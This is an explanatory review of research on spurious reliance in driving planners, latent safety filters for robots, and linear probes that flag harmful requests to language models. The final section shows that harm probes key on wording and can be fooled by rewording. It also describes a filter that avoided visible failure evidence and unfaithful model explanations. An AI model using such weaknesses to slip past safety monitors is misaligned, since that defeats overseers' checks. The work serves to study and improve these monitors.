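Blanking every camera measures how much a planner relies on vision overall, but it can't show whether the planner brakes for the car ahead or for a mailbox. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that works on individual objects and needs no retraining. The audit suits planners that represent each detected road user by its own vector, as VAD and several newer systems do.

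The audit starts with an ablation, in which it replaces one object's vector with a blank, runs the planner again, and measures how far the plan moves. After repeating this for every object, it divides each change by the largest change in the frame to get each object's influence, I, which lies between 0 and 1.

The second step estimates from geometry whether the object could affect the car at all:

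ρ = c · max(π, τ) · ω

The term c is the detector's confidence that the object exists. The path term π measures how much the object, or its predicted motion over the next few moments, overlaps the corridor the car will drive through. The urgency term τ rises towards 1 as a collision gets closer in time, and is zero for an object that will never meet the car. The weight ω depends on the type of object and is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The formula doesn't depend on how often the object accompanied braking in the training data, so such a correlation can't make a mailbox look dangerous.

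The third step combines the two numbers:

score = I · (1 − ρ) · (1 + λσ)

The audit flags an object when its score exceeds 0.5. The last factor raises the score of objects whose influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, where σ measures the variation and λ sets its weight. Estimating σ requires repeated measurements of the same object, but the main tests audit single frames, so the factor has no effect in them. A gate sets the score to zero for any object with ρ of 0.6 or more, so that the audit never flags an object that could plausibly matter.

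Guo and colleagues report average values for five kinds of object in an artificial benchmark, and these show how the formula works.

| Object | Influence I | Plausibility ρ | I · (1 − ρ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 | protected by the gate |
| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.13 | protected by the gate |
| Tree beside the road | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | not flagged |
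| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | flagged |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | not flagged |

The mailbox influences the plan more than the vehicle ahead does, and only the geometry distinguishes them. The billboard's average influence is too low to flag because this planner reacts to billboards only in sunny scenes. If the billboard's influence is near zero in rain and at night, it must be about 0.75 in sunny scenes, which is high enough to flag there.

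With the factor for σ switched off, the gate is redundant, because an object with ρ = 0.6 scores at most 1 × 0.4, which is already below the threshold. Guo and colleagues found that moving the gate between 0.4 and 0.8 made almost no difference to the results, and attributed this to the high plausibility of real hazards. The arithmetic is a simpler explanation for most of that range.

### A benchmark with planted shortcuts

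Real recordings have no labels for which reactions are spurious, so Guo and colleagues generated 400 scenes with 1,781 objects and wrote a mock planner to drive through them. They programmed it to brake for vehicles and pedestrians in its path, but also for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards in the sun. They counted 255 cases of spurious reliance, roughly the number of mailboxes plus a third of the billboards.

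The combined score was compared with each of the signals it draws on, using precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were shortcuts, recall is the share of shortcuts that the method flagged, and F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Geometry alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
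| Invariance across conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Influence and geometry combined | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Flagging objects only by their influence on the planner finds nearly all the shortcuts, but it also flags the vehicle ahead, which the planner should react to strongly. Using geometry alone flags hundreds of trees that the planner ignores.

The invariance test is based on the assumption that a true cause has the same effect in all conditions, so it flags any object whose influence on the planner changes between sun, rain and night. The mock planner sensibly takes extra care around pedestrians at night, so the test flags pedestrians by mistake. It misses the mailboxes because the planner brakes for them in all weather, just as testing at several hospitals can miss a network's reliance on chest tubes.

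The formula searches for influential objects outside the car's path, and Guo and colleagues planted shortcuts of that kind, using static objects beside the road. The F1 of 0.92 shows that the formula can find them. The misses were mostly objects with little influence on the plan and mailboxes near the edge of the lane, where ρ is middling. The audit also sometimes flagged a slow, distant vehicle that was about to cut in. When Guo and colleagues made the mock planner's shortcuts weaker, F1 fell to 0.61, still about twice the score of any other method they tried. Noise in the objects' positions and speeds did little harm.

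Guo and colleagues tested the factor for σ separately on 2,000 invented objects, assigning each a value for every signal. Adding geometry to influence raised precision from 0.66 to 0.99 but cut recall from 0.94 to 0.51, because half of the spurious objects had a middling ρ and an influence that varied with the conditions. Adding σ brought recall back up to 0.83. Because they chose the values, the test confirms that the formula works as designed but doesn't show that real planners produce such patterns.

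### A stability score that could not fail

Besides its audit, CADET includes a repair that blanks the flagged objects while the car is driving and plans again without them. One could test the repair by deleting all the irrelevant objects from a scene and checking that the plan stays the same. Guo and colleagues first defined a stability score this way, as 1 minus the average change in the plan after deleting the objects with low ρ.

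A repair can pass this test without fixing anything. If a repair blanks every object with low ρ, the test deletes objects that are already gone, so the plan cannot change and the score is exactly 1 whatever the planner relied on. This happened with all four versions of the mock planner.

They replaced the test with one that inserts a new object well outside the car's path, runs the audit and the repair on the scene with and without the object, and compares the two plans. The object was not in the scene when the original audit ran, so a repair can pass only if the audit detects the new object or the planner does not react to it.

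| Repair | Score when deleting low-ρ objects | Score when inserting an object | Objects blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.822 | none |
| Blank everything with low ρ | 1.000 | 0.993 | 67% |
| Blank only flagged objects | 0.983 | 0.969 | 13% |

On the insertion test, the audit flagged 80% of the new objects. Nearly all the misses occurred because the objects' influence fell below the threshold, and few were due to the geometry. For a mock planner with stronger shortcuts, the old test overstated the selective repair's score by more, giving 0.99 instead of 0.92.

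Blanking everything with low ρ still scored higher than CADET's own repair on the better test, without worsening the planner's reactions to real hazards. That makes it the better repair for this mock planner, but it gives no diagnosis, since 72% of the objects it removed had never affected the plan. Guo and colleagues conclude that a stability score needs to be reported with the share of objects removed and the accuracy of the flags. The inserted objects remove the circularity of the first test, but they are irrelevant by the same geometric standard that defines ρ, so neither test can show whether that standard is right.

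### The audit of a real planner

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a published planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes containing 4,016 detected objects. The influence figures here are relative changes in the plan, not divided by the largest influence. Removing an object with high plausibility changed the plan by 0.046 on average, or about 5%, while removing one with low plausibility changed it by 0.005. The ratio of about 9.5 suggests that SparseDrive responds mostly to objects that can matter.

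In each frame, they also picked out the implausible object with the most influence. Removing it changed the plan by 0.048 on average, as much as removing an average relevant object. They take this as evidence that spurious reliance is concentrated in particular places, which an average would hide.

The comparison is between a maximum and a mean. A typical frame held about 40 implausible objects, and the largest of 40 small effects will be well above their average even if the planner treats all the objects alike. There were only 64 relevant objects across the whole set in one of the paper's analyses. The figure shows that a single implausible object sometimes changes the plan noticeably, but it is weaker evidence of how often this is a serious fault.

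Dividing by the largest change in the frame can also produce misleading flags, because some object always gets an influence of 1, even when every object barely moves the plan. If that object is a parked car outside the corridor, the audit flags it. CADET flagged 1.63 objects per frame on SparseDrive, compared with 2.26 for influence alone, and some of CADET's flags may mark objects with a negligible effect on the plan.

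Blanking the flagged objects made SparseDrive's ordinary scores slightly worse. The displacement error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and collisions from 0.00% to 0.08%. The collision figure must be based on very few events, because the 81 plans contain only 486 waypoints. Stability improved from 0.887 to 0.896, but real frames have no labels, so Guo and colleagues had to measure it with the deletion test that they had shown to be biased in the repair's favour.

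Guo and colleagues argue that displacement error barely moved because it doesn't measure what a planner relies on, which is consistent with the results from blank cameras. They may be right, but the figures would also fit if some of the flagged objects were useful. A closed-loop test could distinguish these explanations by showing whether the car drives better when the planner doesn't use those objects, but they leave that to future work. In the artificial scene with the largest correction, the repair let the mock planner advance 35.9 metres along a clear road instead of 23.0, but SparseDrive's plans changed far less.

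The geometry is the most debatable part of the audit. It measures whether an object could collide with the car, but an object that couldn't may still be a good reason to slow down. For example, a van stopped in the next lane beside a crossing may be hiding a pedestrian. The van is stationary and outside the corridor, so π, τ and ρ are all zero. If a planner has learned to slow down beside such vans, CADET will count this as a shortcut and the repair will remove it. The formula doesn't measure whether an object is informative, so a reviewer would have to judge that for each flag.

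The audit also covers only objects the planner has detected. It does not test reliance on speed, the shortcut that Li and colleagues found, and it would miss reliance on a building or a patch of light that has no vector. Because it removes objects one at a time, it can also miss a shortcut spread over many objects, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. CADET is a preprint and tests only one real planner, SparseDrive.

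### Retraining the planner

An audit does not remove the habits a planner has learned. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to prevent them from forming. Their example is a planner that sees other cars brake mostly at intersections and learns to slow down at any intersection, even an empty one. The intersection is a confounder, a background condition that affects both what the planner sees and what the human driver does.

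The standard correction in causal inference is the backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, z) · P(z)

Here Y is the plan, S is what the planner perceives, and the sum runs over the possible contexts z. The formula weights each context by how common it is overall, not by how often it accompanies S. Suppose drivers always slow down behind a braking car at an intersection and do so 70% of the time elsewhere. If 90% of braking cars are at intersections, the recordings show drivers slowing in 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 97% of cases. If intersections make up only 20% of all driving, the adjusted figure is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%. The recorded figure is higher because braking cars are concentrated at intersections, where drivers always slow down.

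Planners don't come with a list of contexts, so Tang and colleagues build one. They run an existing version of VAD over the training data, collect its internal vectors, and group them into 10 clusters for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for moving road users. They then train a new network from scratch, with added modules that estimate the part of each vector that the clusters can predict and subtract it before the vector reaches the next stage.

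Compared with a small version of VAD, the retrained planner lowered displacement error from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and collisions from 0.44% to 0.11%. On turns, which are rare in the data, the error fell from 1.07 to 0.69 metres. These are open-loop scores, with the weaknesses described above. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator that gives a more informative result, the planner successfully completed 19.4% of routes, compared with 14.2% for the baseline and 48.6% for the best planner tested.

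Tang and colleagues also repeated the test with false speeds. When the speed was set to zero, the small VAD's error rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres, and the retrained planner's rose from 0.54 to 4.80. They present the smaller increase as a sign that the retrained planner depends less on its own speed, but both errors grew about ninefold. The difference was clearer at an unrealistic 100 metres per second, where the small VAD's error was 18.31 metres and the retrained planner's was 6.01.

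The backdoor adjustment is valid only if the contexts in the sum account for all of the confounding. Here the contexts are clusters of the network's internal vectors, which need not correspond to intersections or to anything else that confuses the network. Better scores show that the added modules help, but not which shortcuts the planner has dropped. An object-level audit of the retrained network would be a natural next test.

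### Driving models that give their reasons in words

Some newer planners are vision-language models, which take in video and produce text. Developers train them to describe the scene and reason about it before choosing an action, hoping this will tie the action to its real causes. But the explanation may not match what matters in the scene. Tang and colleagues show one such model correctly slowing down for a car cutting in, while its written explanation was low clearance under an overpass, which was not a problem.

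Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested counterfactual reasoning about accidents, which means working out what would have happened if an accident's cause had been absent. They trained five open models, with one to seven billion parameters, on videos of accidents and ordinary driving. Each model had to describe the scene and then choose to stop, slow down or keep going. There were two versions of each model, only one of which wrote a passage of counterfactual reasoning before choosing.

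The reasoning made the models more cautious. In a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 45.7% where the right answer was to stop and fell from 59.3% to 45.1% where it was to keep going. The model also recognised more of the accidents and wrongly reported more accidents in ordinary driving. A model that became more likely to report danger, without getting better at detecting it, would produce the same pattern. The shift persisted when Oh and Lee trained the models further with reinforcement learning.

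To test whether the model's decisions depended on the cause of the accident, they made three edited versions of the frames before each collision. One masked the object that caused the accident, another an irrelevant object, and the third a piece of background. They then counted how often the model changed its decision.

| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | Cause masked | Irrelevant object masked | Background masked |
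|---|---|---|---|
| Without counterfactual reasoning | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| With counterfactual reasoning | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |

Human participants changed their decisions mostly when Oh and Lee removed the cause. The model's decisions changed about equally often whatever they removed, and the other models were little or no more selective. This is strong evidence that the written reasoning did not make the decision depend on the cause. But the model's decisions were unstable to begin with, changing almost half the time when a piece of background was removed, and that instability could hide a modest effect of the cause.

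Oh and Lee tested whether words about danger caused the unnecessary caution, since counterfactual passages are full of them. They added text to videos of ordinary driving and counted unnecessary decisions to stop or slow down. With no added text, the model made such decisions in 25% of videos without counterfactual reasoning and 69% with it. With the reasoning, text about hazards raised the figure to 72% and harmless text raised it to 79%. If alarming words simply triggered caution, the text about hazards would have had the larger effect, so the source of the caution remains unclear.

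The same caution can improve a benchmark score. Oh and Lee trained models on an existing counterfactual driving dataset and measured how often the planned path moved at least half a metre to either side. With counterfactual reasoning, the rate fell from 6.6% to 1.9% overall, and from 18.9% to 5.6% in the 1,676 cases where the human driver had made such a move. Because nuScenes consists mostly of driving straight ahead, a model that rarely turns can still achieve a low average displacement error. Oh and Lee suggest that this may account for some of the gains that earlier work attributed to counterfactual reasoning.

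## A robot safety filter that could not see heat

CADET audits a planner by removing objects that the planner has detected, but some hazards, such as heat, are not objects. A pan of wax just above its safe temperature can look the same as one just below it, so a robot with an ordinary camera has to tell them apart using whatever else is in the picture. Experiments from 2025 tested a learned safety predictor under these conditions.

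### From camera images to an override

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced this kind of predictor, called a latent safety filter. The filter checks each action that a robot's usual controller proposes and overrides any that would make a failure unavoidable. The controller can be a trained network or a person steering the robot.

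An encoder compresses the camera images into a set of numbers, z, called the latent state. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Together they form a world model. A failure classifier, ℓ(z), learns from images labelled as safe or failures, and gives a positive number for a safe state and a negative one for a failure.

The classifier alone would react too late. If the robot yanks an open bag of sweets upwards by its closed end, the sweets will spill even if the arm stops at once, although none has fallen yet. The filter therefore learns a value function, V, which is negative once failure is unavoidable. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

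V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) }

Here z′ is the state that the transition model predicts after action a. The value of a state, V, is the lower of its current safety, ℓ, and the best safety the robot can still maintain afterwards. Suppose the current state is safe, with ℓ = 2, but the only two actions lead to states with values of −1 and −3. The better action gives −1, so V is −1 and the robot is already bound to fail.

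In practice Nakamura and colleagues use a discounted version,

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) }

with γ slightly below 1, which makes repeated updates settle on a single answer. They solve it approximately by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything more at this stage. The recordings used to train the world model do need to include some spills.

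While the robot is working, the filter predicts the result z′ of the proposed action. If V(z′) is above a small threshold ε, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it takes a fallback action chosen by a second network, which was trained to maximise V. Because V is also learned, the second network can choose actions that V wrongly scores highly.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't report a failure until step 28, when they had fallen. In a test with a real arm and a bag of Skittles, a poorly trained controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it.

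### Hot wax and hidden rice

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built two tasks around quantities an ordinary camera doesn't show.

In the first experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the wax had to stay below 72°C. The controller kept the pan where it was, so the filter had to lift it before the wax reached that temperature. One filter received only colour images, and another also received infrared images, which show temperature directly. Both learned from 180 recordings of a person moving the pan up from the hotplate.

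The infrared filter lifted the pan in all 20 of its trials. The camera-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20. On average, it took over from the controller early, at an infrared brightness of 0.587, where 0.75 marked overheating, but its fallback action was usually to leave the pan on the hotplate.

Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, because the current observation doesn't show whether the system is safe. Their second task has a prediction gap, in which a failure is obvious once it happens but can't be foreseen from the observations beforehand. The arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was empty in half of the 650 training recordings and contained rice in the rest. A camera can detect spilled rice but not rice inside the bottle, whereas a touch sensor on the robot's finger gives some indication whether the bottle is full.

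For this task they used a simpler filter without a value function. It predicts the outcome of a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, and overrides the chunk if the predicted chance of a spill is too high. They first switched off the override and let the arm pour from a full bottle 50 times. The camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action chunks that caused one. The model with touch did this only once.

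### Why 87% accuracy was misleading

Kim and colleagues propose two checks that don't require running the robot. The first estimates the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing the difference by H(Y) gives a scale from 0, where the observation gives no information about safety, to 1, where it fully determines the label. The remaining uncertainty is hard to compute, so they train a linear probe on the encoder's output and use its average prediction loss instead. The probe's loss can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, so the result is a lower bound on the information.

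| Task and sensor | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.870 | 0.626 | 0.221 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.969 | 0.983 | 0.801 |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| Rice, touch | 0.838 | 0.687 | 0.221 |

Plain accuracy on the wax task, 87% for the colour camera and 97% for infrared, overstates how well the colour camera did because unsafe examples are rare. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe examples and on unsafe ones, is only 63%, where guessing gives 50%. About 10% of the samples were unsafe in the same task's rollout test, described below. If the probe's test images had a similar share, the two accuracy figures imply that it labelled 93% of the safe images correctly but only 32% of the unsafe ones. A rule that always answered "safe" would then have been right 90% of the time, more often than the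 probe.

In the rice results, the camera scores 0.962 on this first check because the label records whether rice has already spilled, which the camera shows very well. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the filter can foresee a spill.

The second check tests the world model's predictions. The model receives three steps of history and a sequence of actions, predicts the next 16 steps without further images (an imagined rollout), and classifies the result as safe or unsafe. On the wax task, the camera-only model wrongly classified about 17% of the safe outcomes as failures, compared with less than 1% for the infrared model. In one example, it predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. This error would help to explain the fallback, because a filter is unlikely to choose a lift if its world model predicts that the pan will then overheat.

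On the rice task, the two models had almost identical overall F1 scores, 0.988 and 0.991. The rounded figures imply that they disagreed on only about 1% of samples. In those cases, the model with touch was right about three quarters of the time, and the camera-only model missed every safe outcome. Most rollouts were presumably easy, either because nothing was going to spill or because rice was already on the plate. Averaging over them hid a fault that was clear when Kim and colleagues looked only at the moments before a spill.

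### A filter that avoided the evidence

In a simulation designed to resemble the wax task, Kim and colleagues drove a small vehicle onto a hot zone. The colour image showed burn marks only after an overheated vehicle had left the zone. A filter with infrared images drove the vehicle out before it overheated. The filter with only colour images stopped it inside the zone, where it burned without visible marks. Leaving would have produced images that the classifier labelled as failures, so staying had the higher predicted value.

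For the real wax task, one remedy needs infrared only during training. The encoder still receives only colour images, but the world model has to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The normalised information in its encoder was 0.15, no higher than before, so the extra training hadn't made the encoder capture more about the current temperature. The rollout predictions did improve. Their F1 score was 0.943, compared with 0.899 for the camera-only model and 0.986 with infrared input.

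The retrained filter could not detect heat any better than the first, but it still took the right action, apparently because it had learned that lifting the pan makes overheating less likely. The inability to detect heat therefore may not fully explain the first filter's failure. The retrained filter's timing remained poor. It took over at an average brightness of 0.522, with wide variation, whereas the filter with infrared input did not take over until 0.695.

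### Missing, dropped or outweighed

A safety filter can fail to account for heat for three reasons. The images may not contain information about heat, the encoder may discard it, or the latent state may contain it while the safety score depends on another cue. The robot's mistakes can look the same in all three cases.

An engineer can tell these cases apart by preparing a matched pair of scenes that differ only in the quantity that matters, such as identical pans of wax at 65 and 75°C, and comparing their images, latent states and safety scores.

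| Fault | Result with matched scenes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Heat is absent from the images | Even a new network trained on the raw images can't tell the scenes apart | Another sensor, or a wider safety margin |
| The encoder drops it | The images differ but the latent states are almost identical | An encoder trained to keep safety information |
| A cue outweighs it | A new probe can read the temperature from the latent state, but the safety score follows the cue | Training examples in which the cue and safety come apart |

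In the last case, the score does not change with temperature, but it might depend on pan height, visible melting or nothing in particular. The engineer therefore also has to change each suspected cue while keeping the temperature fixed.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) used matched scenes to find information that an encoder had dropped. Their simulated robot pushes a ball through a maze containing one block. They made 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball, speed and action but the block in different places, so that the action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. Although the block was visible in every image, the filter built on an ordinary world model failed to distinguish the safe scene from the unsafe one in any pair, because the two latent states were practically identical.

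Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised the share of pairs the filter told apart to only 10%. A separate encoder, trained on the safety labels alone, raised it to 86%. But a second encoder can recover only information in the observation that the first one dropped, because if two scenes produce exactly the same observation, every encoder gives them the same latent state.

Kim and colleagues did not run such a test on the wax. They measured information at the encoder's output, so a score of 0.22 could mean that the images lacked the information or that the encoder had discarded it. The score of 0.15 after training with infrared reconstruction makes the first explanation more likely, because that training rewarded the encoder for keeping any trace of heat. Training a large network directly on the colour images would be a stronger test.

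The experiments show that the camera-only filter failed and that infrared data helped, but they don't show which visual feature the camera-only filter relied on. Visible melting is an obvious candidate, since it often accompanied overheating in the recordings. The height of the pan is another. If the people recording the data tended to lift the pan when the wax was already hot, the model could have learned to treat lifting as a sign of danger. That would fit its wrong prediction about lifting, but nobody tested it. Kim and colleagues did not blank the wax in the images, change the pan's height at a fixed temperature, or show the filter melted wax that had cooled.

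### Confident predictions of the wrong future

A world model can also fail when the robot encounters something missing from the model's training data. The Skittles filter was trained with red bags on a wooden table. It still worked with green and purple bags and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder handled the new appearance, but the transition model could not predict how the M&M's bags, which are stiffer, would move.

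In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered one of the forbidden zones. The model predicted that a car driving into that zone would jump to a safe position elsewhere. A filter that relied on this prediction would approve the manoeuvre.

To fix this, they train several predictors of the next latent state from different starting weights. When the predictions differ by more than a threshold, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure. They tested this on a simulated arm pulling the middle block from a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions. The failure rate was 41% with no filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter overrode the controller about 38% of the time and left 8% of attempts unfinished,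 compared with 7% and 1% for the ordinary one.

Predictors trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that enters a slippery area and moves 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicts. The predictors' disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. Another monitor, which compares the value function with its training target, read zero for several steps after the car reached the slippery area. The value function and its target both came from the same faulty world model, so their agreement did not show that either was right.

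Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. When recent errors have been large, the filter takes the lowest value of V over a wider range of states around its next prediction. They tested this on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan, replaying recorded movements in 480 runs. When they fed the world model delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many throws that would otherwise have missed as the best competing filter did. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, the disagreement-based filter had the fewest failures, but it often stalled.

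The new method is reactive, so it needs to observe some error before it can become more cautious. It also measures error only in what the encoder keeps. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show why this matters with a system that has two quantities. In a simple version, safety is

h = 1 − x₁ − x₂

and the encoder keeps only x₁. Suppose x₁ stays at zero, while x₂ grows exponentially if it starts above zero. A run with x₂ = 0 stays safe forever, and a run that starts at x₂ = 0.01 eventually becomes unsafe. Both produce the same latent states and the same actions. The world model predicts those latent states perfectly, so its measured error is zero, and no monitor that receives only latent states and actions can distinguish the two runs.

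The proof depends on the hidden danger growing without limit. If the hidden quantity levels off, or the harm it can do is limited, the filter can compensate with a fixed safety margin. Wax on a hotplate eventually stops getting hotter, but if the hotplate can heat it past 72°C, a margin that covers the hottest possible wax could require the robot never to heat the wax at all.

### The cost of caution

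Kim and colleagues handled the prediction gap by making the filter more cautious. They used the 50 pours that had ended in a spill to set the override threshold so that the filter would miss about 12% of comparable spills. This procedure, called conformal calibration, works even with a poor predictor, provided later spills resemble those used to set the threshold. The camera-only filter had given many real spills a low probability, so it now had to override any chunk with a predicted spill chance of 2% or more, compared with 24% for the filter with touch.

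With a full bottle, both filters allowed a spill in 7 of 50 trials, or 14%. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed the movement in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%. Calibration had equalised the spill rates, but the camera-only filter achieved its rate by blocking most safe movements.

In the maze experiment, Mootz and colleagues measured how much of this caution comes from the latent state itself. They grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and calculated the share of safe actions that fell into a cell with at least one unsafe action, which they call the overlap. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe action in the data must refuse every action in those cells, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse.

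They then trained an ordinary classifier, which can make finer distinctions than the cells allow, on each latent state and calibrated it to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| Encoder used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own encoder | 0.96–0.97 | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16.1% | 72% |

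Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The separate safety encoder reduced these figures to 6% and 1%. The other two filters kept wall hits to 1% or less, partly because they stopped the planner before it reached most of its goals.

The 2% limit also hid a failure specific to the block. The filter on the world model's own encoder met the limit overall, but it accepted 15.3% of the actions that were unsafe only because of the block, compared with 2.9% for the separate safety encoder. Most hazards in the data involved walls, which a filter can avoid using the ball's position and speed, so good performance on those offset the failure to detect the block.

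These results come from one simulated maze and one world model. The overlap also depends on how finely the researchers divide the cells, though the separate encoder had the lowest overlap at each resolution they tried. The calibration used randomly chosen actions, so the 2% limit may not hold when a planner proposes actions that it predicts will lead to its goal.

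## Probes for harmful requests that learned wording

In the wax experiment, the camera images probably lacked the information that the safety filter needed. The text of a request to a language model usually contains enough information to judge the request. A safety predictor that uses the model's activations can still go wrong by relying on how harmful requests are worded in its training data.

### Training a harm probe

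A developer starts with prompts labelled harmful or harmless, runs each one through the language model, and records the activations at one layer. These are usually the activations for the last token (a word or piece of a word), because by then the model has processed the whole prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B they form a list of 4,096 numbers, x. The developer then fits a linear classifier,

score = w · x + b

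and treats a positive score as a sign of harm. The language model itself stays unchanged, and the probe costs almost nothing to run because the model computes the activations anyway.

Many researchers took the high accuracy of such probes as evidence that the model itself distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A linear classifier only computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, so they reasoned that the model must already have done most of the computation needed to tell the two apart. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) uses this reasoning to conclude from AUROCs above 0.9 that harmful intent is largely linearly separable before the model begins its answer.

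Only accuracy on held-out prompts can support this argument, because a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of its training prompts perfectly when the activations have more dimensions than there are prompts. But the held-out prompts often come from the same datasets as the training prompts. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for example, divides about 100,000 prompts from a single dataset into training, validation and test sets. The harmful prompts also often come from one collection and the harmless ones from another, as the positive and negative X-rays did in the COVID studies. Any difference between the collections, such as sentence form or vocabulary, then predicts the label.

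### Four tests of what the probes had learned

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one harmless and one harmful dataset, using at most 500 prompts from each, and held out a fifth of the prompts. Accuracy on the held-out prompts was above 98%, in line with earlier work.

They then tested the probes on new datasets. The training data combined Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, with one of two harmful collections. The test data came from Dolly, which is also harmless, and from HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests. One probe's accuracy on Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, fell from 99.6% on familiar data to 29.5% on HarmBench and 34.2% on AdvBench. The worst result came from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, with ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful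 training data. That probe labelled every HarmBench request as harmless, for an accuracy of 0.0%.

Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so the probe must have applied a consistent rule. It may have partly learned to tell questions from instructions, since HarmBench, like Alpaca, consists mostly of instructions. That can't be the whole rule, because Dolly contains many questions and the probe labelled 89.8% of Dolly correctly.

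An accuracy of zero also doesn't mean that the scores were useless, since they may all have shifted below the threshold, as they did in the training runs against a frozen probe. About 10% of the Dolly prompts scored above the threshold and every HarmBench prompt scored below it, so the AUROC between the two sets could have been anything up to 0.90. Later studies that report AUROCs on new datasets find a clear decline but not a total failure.

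For the second test, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier as a word-count baseline. It counts how often each word or short sequence of words occurs in the harmful and harmless training prompts, then adds up that evidence to classify a new prompt. Its accuracy on the familiar data ranged from 84% to 100%, and was mostly above 95%. A classifier can therefore pass the usual test without understanding any sentence, so the probes' accuracy on that test is weak evidence that they detect anything deeper than word patterns. The result does not prove that the probes also count words, since two classifiers can reach the same answers in different ways.

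In the third test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harm from the harmful prompts while keeping their grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Each original and its cleaned version form a matched pair. In the fourth test, GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the form. For probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench, the results were:

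| Probed model | Original prompts | Cleaned | Cleaned and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The middle column shows accuracy on the cleaned prompts, which are harmless. The Gemma probe's accuracy of 24.4% therefore means that it wrongly called 75.6% of them malicious. After the rewording, it raised false alarms on only 17.3%. Since both versions were meant to be equally harmless, the difference must come mostly from their form.

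Other kinds of classifier did no better on the cleaned prompts. Logistic regression and a small neural network both scored between about 23% and 30% with the same Gemma activations. The choice of layer didn't matter much either. Even probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, classified about 94% to 98% of familiar prompts correctly but failed on new ones, which suggests that shallow cues are enough for much of the usual test.

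The cleaning was imperfect. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sound or look like the original word, and gave "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money". Some cleaned prompts may therefore be odd enough to confuse a probe for reasons unrelated to the form of harmful requests. They also don't report how the probes classify the original, harmful prompts after the same rewording. If the rewording makes a probe classify every prompt as harmless, the recovery in the last column would come with more missed harmful requests.

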